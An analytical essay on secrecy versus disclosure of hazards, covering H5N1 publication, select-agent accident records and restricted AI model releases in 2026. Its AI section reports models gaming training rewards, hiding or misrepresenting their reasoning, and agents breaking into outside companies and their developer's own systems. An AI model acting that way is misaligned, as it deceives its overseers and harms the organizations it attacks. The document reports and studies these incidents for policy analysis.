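Some harms are so large that a tiny chance of one outweighs everything else in the calculation. Suppose publishing the process also gave someone a one-in-a-million chance of killing 100 million people. That adds 100 expected deaths to prevented misuse, for a total of about 113. Full secrecy is now far better than publication, and the cleared-reviewer option is better than full secrecy by only about 0.3. If the chance is two in a million, full secrecy is better by about 14. Nobody can tell one in a million from two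 in a million for an attack that has never happened, so the formula can't settle the choice between cleared reviewers and full secrecy.

People who use this argument for secrecy often apply it only to misuse. If an unrepaired flaw in the plant had a one-in-50,000 chance of killing 100 million people, the expected harm from lost scrutiny would also rise by 100. Whether a flaw could kill that many people depends on the technology. A fault in a bomb's safety mechanism can kill many people, but far fewer than a war fought with copies of the bomb. A virus can cause the same epidemic whether someone releases it deliberately or it escapes through a faulty seal.

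A holder of hazardous information can at least do the calculation twice, once with the remote catastrophes on both sides and once without them. If both results favor the same choice, the catastrophes don't affect it. Otherwise, the choice depends on how much weight to give very unlikely, very bad outcomes, which is partly an ethical question.

### Waiting before publishing

The company can publish a secret later but can't make published information secret again. Esvelt warns that a single well-meaning scientist could irretrievably release a technological hazard. This irreversibility is a good reason to wait if the company expects to learn something in the meantime.

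Suppose the company thinks publishing is equally likely to cause 25.4 deaths or none, an average of 12.7. A year's study would show which. Withholding the information for that year loses a tenth of the ten years' scrutiny, which leads to 2 deaths. If the study finds no danger, the company publishes and the total stays at 2. If it finds a danger, the company keeps the secret, and the lost scrutiny leads to 20 deaths in total. Waiting is therefore better, because it averages 11 deaths and publishing at once averages 12.7.

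That result depends on the company publishing if the study finds no danger. If the chance that it won't is more than about 19%, the company should publish now. This seems a real worry, because people who keep a secret seldom face a deadline for reconsidering it. American law, for instance, sets no date on which Restricted Data becomes public. A fixed expiry date, such as the limit of one to five years that the Pentagon's task force proposed in 1970, would make a temporary restriction more likely to end. Cleared reviewers would also help, by reducing the scrutiny lost during each year of waiting.

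Accidents are also irreversible. If the plant releases its poison during the year of study, publishing the process afterwards may protect other towns, but it cannot help the town already poisoned.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far the example has had a single decision-maker, but often several people hold the same information and any of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that such a group will publish too often, even if every member cares only about the common good.

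In their model, publication has a true value that nobody knows. Each holder's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and holders publish if their own estimate is above zero, so in practice the most optimistic holder decides. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One holder has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. With five holders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%.

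Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. Holders can share their reasoning, although sharing may itself spread the hazard. They can demand a larger apparent benefit before they act. If the true value varies from case to case about as much as the errors do, the best threshold for the apparent benefit is 0.54 for two holders and 1 for four. Holders can also accept a joint decision, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different sources) until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975.

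The curse works in the other direction when any one person can block an initiative. Suppose five offices must all approve the release of a safety report, and release would do good, with a value of +1. The chance that at least one office wrongly refuses is again 58%. Vetoes therefore lead to too much secrecy for the same reason that scientists who each decide alone reveal too much, so the curse is not in itself an argument for secrecy.

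Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. If he had followed the advice and imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession and argues that acting alone has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included outsiders.

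The model also fits leaking a recipe better than reporting a fault, because it treats each holder's silence as an honest judgement that publication would do harm. That assumption is plausible for scientists who have independently found a dangerous result, but much less so for officers who know that a missile is unsafe and that a complaint would damage their careers. Their silence is weak evidence about whether the public should know, so an officer who disagrees has less reason to defer to them.

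Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where no such checks exist, chiefly in rare disasters, badly regulated industries and new technologies. There is often no such check after hazardous information is published.

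### Decision-makers who benefit from secrecy

The formula measures what is good for everyone, but the official who estimates its inputs may have private reasons to keep information secret. Shapiro and Siegel assumed in their model that the government wants to maximize social welfare, then surveyed 186 American security officials about how they decide. About 53% thought a political backlash "very likely" if they released information about a weak point that terrorists then attacked, and 40% gave the risk of backlash a lot of weight. Officials will seldom face the same anger when their secrecy leaves a flaw unfixed, because the public may never find out that anyone could have caught it.

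In the chemical example, an official will choose full secrecy over publication if they count each death from an undiscovered flaw as less than about 64% of a death from an attack. This can happen without anyone lying, if the official worries somewhat more about the deaths that would bring blame.

Swire's 2001 draft argues that government agencies have strong incentives to hide too much about their computer security because they face no market test, and that companies with monopoly power tend to do the same. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, which extends Swire's model, treats the wish to beat competitors as a motive for secrecy separate from security. A chemical company may fear terrorists and also be glad that its rivals can't copy its process. If it cites only terrorism, a regulator will find it hard to tell how much of the secrecy is for the public's benefit.

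After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American nuclear regulator revised its rules on which attacks a power plant must be able to repel. It left out some weapons that intelligence assessments considered a threat, because the industry thought them too expensive to defend against. Shapiro and Siegel think public exposure can push companies to spend more on protection than they otherwise would, though they don't argue that these rules were inadequate. The plants' owners had an obvious interest in avoiding such pressure.

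Scientists also have a career interest in publishing. Lewis and colleagues point out that researchers seldom get tenure for papers they decided not to publish. A scientist may therefore exaggerate how easily misusers could find a result anyway, just as a manager may exaggerate how well the staff can find their own mistakes.

The manager's exaggeration is harder to correct because outsiders can't inspect secret work to see how many faults the staff have missed, whereas they can check the library for a supposedly available result. In the example, the company only has to claim that its staff would fix a flaw 70% of the time, instead of 60%, to make full secrecy look better than publication. Someone outside the company should supply that figure, perhaps by giving the staff a design with known faults and counting how many they find.

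## Biology: the 2012 bird flu papers and laboratory safety records

In the chemical company example, the best choice was to keep the process secret but show it to thirty vetted reviewers. American officials tried something similar in 2011 with two papers on bird flu. They could not find a workable way to show the details only to the people who needed them, and four months later the government supported publishing both papers.

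H5N1 bird flu began infecting people in 1997. By May 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). The true death rate may have been lower, because the count left out people who never saw a doctor. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and scientists didn't know whether it could ever spread easily between people.

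Two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then produced altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

### Publishing the conclusion without the method

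NIH did not realize that the results could be misused until the groups submitted their papers. White House security staff raised concerns, and the health department consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of biologists, lawyers and security experts. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) reported the board's nonbinding recommendation that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments.

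In Bostrom's terms, its members unanimously wanted to release the idea and withhold the data. In an article reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they explained that the result alone was valuable because governments could now prepare for a virus that might arise naturally.

The plan also required a way to get the details to people with a legitimate need, and NIH said the government was working on one. Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute that had funded the work, told AFP (2011) that researchers with appropriate credentials would have access, so it was "not like classified information". *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that *Science* agreed to cut details from Fouchier's paper only if the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving them to every responsible scientist who asked.

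### Who could have used the details

In *Osterholm's Letter to the National Institute of Health* (2012), Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, quoted a flu researcher who thought that only a handful of laboratories could have made the discovery, but that many more could act on it once the details were published.

The 22 scientists and officials who met at the WHO in February 2012 doubted that removing the details from the papers would keep them secret. They pointed out that the methods were already in wide use, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Both views can be right, since a leading flu laboratory might well have repeated the work from the conclusion alone, while a less specialized one would have needed the published details.

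Amateurs would have gained little from the published methods. Gottron and Shea note that using them would have required further knowledge and skill, and the AI trials described earlier suggest that beginners still struggle with laboratory work. The restriction would therefore have mattered most for trained virologists outside the leading groups. Hardly any of them would want to start a pandemic, but one might be enough, and nobody on the board could measure the chance that one would try.

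Kwok-Yung Yuen, a microbiologist in Hong Kong, supported the cuts but did not expect them to stop a rogue individual or government. Yuen argued in *The fight over flu* (Fouchier, Osterhaus and colleagues, 2012), a set of short proposals in *Nature*, that the cuts would allow time to find and stockpile drugs and vaccines. That is a good reason for delay if somebody uses the time, but it would have been a poor reason for permanent secrecy.

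Publication could also lead to accidents. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board worried about what might happen if other laboratories repeated the experiments, though this was at first a secondary concern. The formula in the previous section omits this effect because it counts only the accidents that publication helps prevent. If each laboratory has a 1% chance of letting a virus escape in a year, and publication prompts five more to take up the work, the chance of at least one additional escape is about 5% a year. Most escapes might infect nobody, but preventing them should still count somewhat in favor of restricting a method.

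### Who would have been shut out

Flu surveillance laboratories had the most obvious use for the details. They test samples from birds and patients, and the details might have helped them recognize a natural virus that was becoming more dangerous. One of the Dutch researchers said in AFP's *Killer flu virus threat over-hyped* (2011) that countries with outbreaks needed the information quickly to watch for the changes.

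Yuen wanted directors of public health laboratories in the WHO's surveillance network to learn the warning signs under a confidentiality agreement, even if the journals never printed the methods. John Steinbruner, an arms control scholar, proposed in the same set of articles that an international committee should vet readers, show them the papers only on a screen and record who had seen them. He didn't want national security officials to dominate the process, because he thought they would judge scientists by citizenship and shut out countries where terrorists had found refuge, including some of the few where people had died of H5N1.

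Other people with a stake in surveillance expected the details to help less. Osterholm consulted officials at the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organization for Animal Health, who generally responded that, without major new resources and government commitment, the information would not fundamentally change surveillance in most of the affected countries. Osterholm opposed publishing Fouchier's paper and was reporting private conversations, so his account is not neutral evidence. But Kawaoka, who wanted his own paper published, also said that looking for dangerous traits was more important than looking for particular genetic changes.

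Withholding the papers' methods would have affected biosafety experts less than the surveillance laboratories. The board wanted both papers to say more about the precautions that protected laboratory workers and the public, and the most useful evidence about accidents came from elsewhere. Lynn Klotz and Ed Sylvester, also writing in *The fight over flu*, counted three documented escapes of especially dangerous viruses since 2003, all involving SARS. They divided these by just over 300 laboratory-years of research to get the 1% figure used above. For the 42 laboratories they studied, the chance of at least one escape in a year was 1 − 0.99⁴², or 34%. They did not need the papers' methods for this calculation, but more accident records would have helped.

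### Why nobody could build the channel

The decision to withhold details made the papers subject to export controls. In the United States and the Netherlands, these controls cover information that could help someone make weapons, as well as equipment. Basic research is normally exempt, but only while researchers share it openly. GBH's *Bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains that the two groups lost this exemption once they agreed to limit who could read their papers, and could not freely send the details to colleagues abroad. When the board met again in March, officials had to obtain special licences before its foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts saw only printed copies, which they had to give back.

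Participants at the WHO meeting also found that nobody had settled who would qualify for access, which organization would decide, or how recipients around the world would keep the details confidential. They concluded that redaction was not viable for these two papers, given how urgently public health laboratories needed the information.

Secrecy might also have reduced the supply of viruses to study. Under an agreement WHO members adopted in 2011, countries shared flu samples and were supposed to receive a share of the benefits. Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, warned in Medical Xpress (2011) that apparent censorship could harm that arrangement. Losing samples from a country with outbreaks would probably have harmed surveillance more than leaving two papers incomplete.

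In early 2012, the board was waiting for a system that nobody had built. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that no good international mechanism existed and no agency was willing to run one. Officials might have arranged the licences and found a host if they had started before the papers reached the journals, and researchers have since set up tiered access for hazardous protein design data.

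### The reversal

By the March meeting, the board's original choice was no longer available. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR, in a story that GBH republished, that officials had said it would be impossible to share the details with some people and not others. That seemed to leave only full publication or none. In the chemical example too, publication is the better choice once the cleared reviewers are unavailable.

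The board also had new evidence from the two groups' revised and clarified papers, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

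| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Dissenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could someone misuse it soon? | Apparently not, because the altered viruses did not seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed to be both |
| Would it help surveillance? | It might improve surveillance and help officials prepare vaccines | Probably not in the near term, and it might distract from more important natural changes |
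| Does the government need a way to share such details selectively? | Yes | Yes |

The first disagreement was over a factual question, how dangerous the virus was, even though all eighteen people had read the same paper and heard its author. Open publication would let many more virologists examine that question, but if the dissenters were right, it would also give people who wanted to misuse the research what they needed. Even the majority said the paper should not include any further information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and transmissible.

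Osterholm, one of the six, accused NIH of arranging a one-sided meeting. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) reports his complaint that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the work did similar research and had an interest in the outcome. He also said nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken, and the security briefing did not cover rogue scientists or careless laboratories.

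Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, rejected the charge. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports her reply that officials from the US Department of Agriculture and the WHO had represented surveillance, that many members had found the briefing thorough, and that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda. She also said the board's members were impartial experts. This is a reasonable defence of the vote, but it does not answer Osterholm's complaint that no disinterested specialist had advised the board on the technical question.

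The secrecy of the review made such disputes harder to resolve. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's full paper, recalled in *H5N1* (2014) that people who had not read the papers criticized the board, and that inaccurate leaks appeared in the press. Members could not correct the leaks without breaking their promise of confidentiality. Ehrlich wanted an independent commission with its own staff and budget, where the agency that had funded a piece of research would have only a limited part in discussing it.

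NIH's director accepted the board's advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, after a delay over Dutch export controls. Nobody is publicly known to have misused either paper, but that is weak evidence about the danger, since misuse was always unlikely in any given year.

The majority's decision was defensible given its options, mainly because withholding the papers threatened international cooperation on flu. The evidence that publication would greatly improve surveillance was weaker. Yuen's proposal would probably have been better than either full publication or complete secrecy, because it would have given the surveillance laboratories the part they could use. It failed for lack of lawyers and administrators, which a government can provide in advance.

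American policy moved towards reviewing risky research before its results were ready to publish. Under rules announced in March 2012, agencies had to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins for possible misuse. NIH examined 785 projects and found ten that raised serious concern, seven of them on flu. In 2013 the health department adopted stricter conditions for funding experiments like Fouchier's. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) lists these conditions, one of which is that researchers must expect to share the results broadly. An experiment whose results would have to stay secret should therefore not be funded.

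### What the 2002 act withholds

The accident records that Klotz and Sylvester needed come under a different restriction. In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and five people died. Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. Laboratories must register if they hold *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. The U.S. Code requires a national database of who holds each one and where.

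The act also creates exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets anyone request federal records. The first, quoted on the National Select Agent Registry's *Freedom Of Information Act* page, bars agencies from releasing registration or transfer papers, or information from them that shows which agent a particular laboratory holds. Other exemptions cover the database, site-specific security measures, and every notification of a release, theft or loss. Agencies can remove a laboratory's identity from an inspection report only if they decide that disclosure would endanger public health or safety, but they can withhold an accident notification without deciding this.

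These records differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker:

| Record | Possible use to an attacker | Possible use to a reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Locks, guards and alarms | Planning a break-in | Testing the security |
| Which laboratory holds which agent | Choosing a target | Preparing local hospitals and emergency services |
| Notification of an accident | Usually little, unless it describes a weakness that nobody has repaired | Finding common causes and estimating how often accidents happen |
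| Inspection report | Finding an unrepaired weakness | Seeing whether a laboratory keeps making the same mistake |

The case for hiding the first kind of record is strong, but the case for hiding locations is weaker because scientists normally put their addresses on their papers. A complete list would still save a thief some searching, and the earlier cases show that an assembled account can be more useful than scattered facts. Insiders are also a threat. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the case. If the FBI was right, the attacker already worked with the material and needed no federal records to find it.

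An accident notification would seldom help an attacker steal a virus or grow one. Knowing that a glove tore in a laboratory two years ago, for example, does not help with either.

### What outsiders found about accidents

Some of the best evidence came from records that the act did not cover. In February 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning laboratory equipment. The university did not report the infection to federal regulators, as the law required. The Sunshine Project, a small group that monitored biological weapons research, uncovered it in 2007 through requests under Texas's public records law. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps regulate these laboratories, then suspended the university's work with select agents, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty. The federal exemption could not have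 kept the infection secret from attackers, because the university had not told the regulators about it.

In 2015, reporters for *USA Today* investigated laboratories across the country and found hundreds of mistakes and near misses. They reported that more than 100 laboratories had committed serious safety or security breaches, but federal regulators kept the names of those laboratories secret. The reporters identified more than 200 high-security laboratories from other sources, so the secrecy did little to hide where such work took place. However, it made it harder for people living nearby to learn whether their local laboratory had committed serious breaches.

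Even the government's best-known laboratories made mistakes. As Epstein recounts, in 2014 the CDC and NIH reported live anthrax in supposedly inactivated samples, forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and a harmless type of bird flu contaminated with H5N1. An Agriculture Department laboratory that had received the contaminated flu from the CDC noticed the problem, but the CDC's leaders did not hear about it for more than a month. In 2015 a private company in Maryland discovered that the Army had sent it live anthrax. The Army had been sending such samples to laboratories in the United States and abroad for about a decade. Because they had the material and could test it, the Agriculture Department laboratory and the Maryland company caught errors that the senders had missed.

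The 2002 act does not let agencies withhold information from Congress, so the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, could see more than the public. In 2016 it examined failures to inactivate pathogens properly. The regulators knew of ten incidents between 2003 and 2015, and the GAO found eleven more. The regulators had missed these partly because they did not ask laboratories to identify such incidents on the reporting form. In 2017 the GAO warned that the regulators were not fully independent, because they belonged to departments that also ran some of the laboratories.

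The GAO's work is good evidence for vetted review as an alternative to publication. Its auditors more than doubled the count without giving the public any laboratory's security plans. But they study a subject only when Congress asks or they decide to, and agencies can ignore their recommendations. A laboratory that is named publicly also has to answer to its neighbours, who may be more persistent than an auditor.

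### What more records could show

Klotz and Sylvester's 34% estimate shows how much the missing records matter, because it rests on only three escapes in 300 laboratory-years. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the yearly chance of an escape from one laboratory could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. For 42 laboratories, the chance of at least one escape in a year is then between 8% and 71%. That range is too wide to help an official decide whether to build more laboratories or close some.

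Suppose reviewers examined complete records covering 3,000 laboratory-years and found 30 escapes. The estimate would still be 1%, but the range for 42 laboratories would narrow to between 25% and 45%. The records would also show which laboratories and procedures had caused the escapes, which could help in trying to prevent the next one. A public version could omit names and addresses, although researchers would need some way to tell whether several accidents happened at the same place.

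Congress has slowly given accidents more attention. Until 2022, the examples in the act's section on safeguards mentioned only the risk of terrorism. An amendment that year added the risks from release, theft or loss, according to the notes in the U.S. Code, but left the disclosure exemptions unchanged. The law already required annual reports to Congress on the number and nature of thefts, losses and releases. Since 2016 the regulators have also published yearly totals without naming the laboratories, so outsiders can see whether the national total is rising but can't tell which laboratory is responsible.

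In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise the rules on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The order called for a public source of information about federally funded projects of this kind, including ones the government had stopped. Such a source could have brought the H5N1 experiments to wider attention before the papers were written, but it would not show how safely a laboratory had done the work. Releasing the accident notifications would take an act of Congress, because an executive order cannot repeal the 2002 exemptions.

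### A method and a safety record

The case for withholding information is stronger for the H5N1 advice than for the 2002 exemptions, though both concern dangerous pathogens. Withholding the method in Fouchier's paper could have denied real help to some skilled misusers, and biosafety experts could still have examined the laboratory's precautions without it. An accident notification contains evidence about a laboratory's precautions and usually no method, so withholding it prevents little misuse and deprives safety reviewers of evidence they need.

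The restriction on the H5N1 papers was also much more likely to end than the secrecy about laboratory accidents. The authors and journals wanted to publish the papers, and within two months of the board's first advice the WHO was pressing for publication too. Laboratories have no similar incentive to publicize their accidents, and neighbours cannot request the report on an accident they don't know about. Congress could partly correct this imbalance by applying the test for inspection reports to accident notifications. An agency would then have to explain what danger it expected from disclosure before it withheld a laboratory's name.

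## AI: models held back from the public

In the bird flu dispute, a journal could have printed a laboratory's precautions without printing its method. AI developers can also release some information and withhold the rest. A company might publish its safety tests but not let anyone download the model, or sell access to the model but withhold how it behaved in testing. Which misusers and reviewers are shut out depends on what the company withholds.

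### What a developer can withhold

Developers usually guard a model's weights most closely. Anyone who has them can run the model where the developer can't monitor it and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Most companies keep the weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, which lets them filter requests and close accounts. They can also withhold their research methods, their test results, or the fact that a model has a particular ability.

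| Withheld | Misusers it mainly hinders | Reviewers it mainly shuts out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Groups that can run a model but not train one | Researchers who study a model's inner workings |
| Use of the model | People with little skill or money | Anyone who wants to test how it behaves |
| Research methods | Rival states, and companies that misusers might later rely on | Scientists who could find a fault in the training |
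| Test results | Attackers choosing which model to try | People checking the developer's safety claims |
| Existence of a capability | Rivals deciding whether to pursue it | Nearly everyone outside the company |

Once a model is on sale, withholding its test results prevents the least misuse, because attackers can try the model themselves. Hiding a capability excludes the most reviewers, because nobody can ask to test a model they haven't heard of. Hiding it may still slow a rival, just as secrecy about the atomic bomb kept other governments unsure whether one would work.

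Companies don't hide capabilities consistently. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Rivals learned that an AI model could do this, and mathematicians could check the proof, but safety researchers outside the company still couldn't examine the model.

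### The limited releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that selected defenders could repair their software before attackers had similar AI help. The early testers included Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial control systems. In June the American bank Fifth Third received an invitation to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity initiative, according to PYMNTS's *Fifth Third Joins Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026).

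These organizations were given Mythos to check their own systems, not to evaluate the model. A bank looking for weaknesses in its payment software has no particular reason to test whether Mythos deceives its users. The limited release gave defenders a head start, but it probably did much less for scrutiny of Mythos itself.

The loudest complaints about exclusion came after the US government stepped in. On 9 June Anthropic launched two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with new safeguards against misuse (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*, 2026). Three days later it disabled access in response to an export control directive. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) describes a partial suspension, while Hale's *'Way out of line'* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew both models for all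 users.

Cisco and Dragos kept the older preview, but the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (Euronews, 2026) called the episode a "wake-up call". *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (BanklessTimes, 2026) reported that a group of cybersecurity experts had urged the Trump administration to ease the limits. By 24 June, the government faced a lawsuit. On 1 July, Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that Fable was coming back with more safeguards. Requests that triggered its security controls would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

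Anthropic had chosen organizations by what they would do with the model, whereas the government was restricting foreign access. John Steinbruner had feared something similar in the bird flu case, warning that security officials would judge scientists by their citizenship. An agency that defends European networks is unlikely to misuse the model, so excluding it prevented little harm, and a hostile state could still try to steal the weights.

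Anthropic was probably only months ahead of its rivals. In July, three months after the Mythos restriction began, OpenAI agents broke into a real company, though mostly using a model that OpenAI had not released. On 30 September Google announced that it would withhold its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). These events suggest that Anthropic's rivals were not years behind, though they don't show that either model equalled Mythos Preview at finding flaws.

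Google first gave Argon to a very limited group working on cyber defence. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) explains that Google planned to widen access once it was satisfied that the model was robust enough. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan and paying software developers would get access next, according to *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026). On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced that the model was available to everyone.

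The restriction lasted 13 days. That might be long enough for a few large companies to repair their worst flaws, but not for a hospital that updates its computers twice a year. The restriction also probably prevented little misuse, because rival models were already on sale and Schenck describes Argon's test scores as highly competitive, not far ahead of everyone else's. But little scrutiny was lost, since outside researchers could test the model once the restriction ended.

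### Models that may never come out

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI now want an indefinite restriction. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. One proposal is for the companies to keep future models internal and sell products built on them to businesses and scientists. Another is for them to stop training new models.

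According to Mills, some employees worry that models are getting better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and that some models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. These sources are anonymous, and employees who feel comfortable with the models may have had less reason to talk to a reporter. But many employees would gain financially from a release, which makes the concern more credible.

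Both companies responded to the article. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when doing so was costly. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. Testing before sale therefore suits AI models less well than products such as cars and toys, whose main danger is to the customer. By 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked an outside company during an internal test. Claude models had also broken into three companies while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions, as Gioino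 (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'*.

Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that developers often run their newest models with safeguards switched off. He suggested that this might have contributed to some of the incidents, though he did not say which. If developers do this, withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but the risk of accidents remains inside the company, where fewer people can notice them.

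Brinton proposes in *If it's not safe for the public* that developers be allowed to do their AI research only with models they have already released. From late February to late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capabilities index. The rule would close that gap and let the public see progress as it happened. But it would give a company that badly wanted to use a dangerous model a reason to release it.

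### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo made the general argument for openness in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies were keeping new capabilities to themselves for three to nine months. He expected them to wait longer with AGI because they would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

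His first premise is that very few people would judge whether the system was safe. A few dozen staff would study it, and about as many executives and White House officials would decide which of the staff's worries to take seriously. The officials would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a system that its makers wrongly believed to be *aligned*, meaning that it had the goals they intended.

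A small, secret group can sometimes get a question like this right. The Manhattan Project physicists, whom Kokotajlo cites, correctly answered whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. He replies that AI researchers have nothing comparable to the laws of physics from which to calculate an answer. He adds that SpaceX's test rockets still blow up, even though its engineers have those laws and detailed simulations.

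The evidence for the first premise has been mixed since he wrote. Enough employees know about the unreleased models that two dozen people described the debates to Mills, and both companies have disclosed serious incidents. But only three outsiders carried out the METR investigation at OpenAI. Kokotajlo also concedes that more reviewers might not change the decision, because the same few people would still make it.

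His second premise is that rival states, China above all, will find out what is happening anyway. To test this, it helps to separate knowing about a model from having its weights. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should usually defeat:

| Level | Should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
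| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

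Nevo and colleagues judged that nobody could yet reach the fifth level, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. Anthropic did not claim that the security standard it adopted in May 2025 would stop states that specifically targeted the company. So the premise is plausible even for weights if a leading state makes stealing them a top priority. It is much less plausible for a criminal gang, which a company at the third level should usually be able to stop.

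The events of July 2026 also give reason to doubt that developers' secrets were safe. OpenAI's own agents compromised its computers, and this went on for some time. The agents started from inside the company, so the incident is an imperfect guide to what foreign hackers could do. But a developer that can't contain its own software may also struggle against a skilled intruder.

Kokotajlo argues that even if rivals don't have the weights, publishing a company's test results and its reasons for thinking a model safe would give China little it hadn't already learned by spying, and little that would help it build a better model. That seems right about most safety arguments but is more doubtful for test results, because a country might fund a line of research only after learning that it had worked elsewhere.

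Rival companies are a harder problem for him. An American AI company probably doesn't spy on its competitors as well as the Soviet Union spied on Los Alamos, so it might learn far more from a publication than a foreign state would. It could see which research direction was working and use that to raise money. With access to the model, it could also train its own model on the answers, a technique called *distillation*. Developers that release their weights could then pass the improvement on to everyone, including people who would misuse it.

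Kokotajlo once shared this worry, but now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless. His better answer is that governments could impose the same rule on every company. No company would then fall behind because it was the only open one, although the whole field might still move faster. A rule that bound only American companies would also give foreign companies information without requiring any in return.

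The third premise is that openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Kokotajlo suggests giving at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model that a company uses internally. If thirty staff did the work before, more than 300 times as many people would now be doing it. But the chance of catching a flaw doesn't grow in proportion. Suppose each of the thirty has a 5% chance of noticing it, and each outsider, who knows less and spends less time, has a 0.01% chance. The staff alone would catch the flaw 79% of the time, and adding ten thousand outsiders would raise that to 92%.

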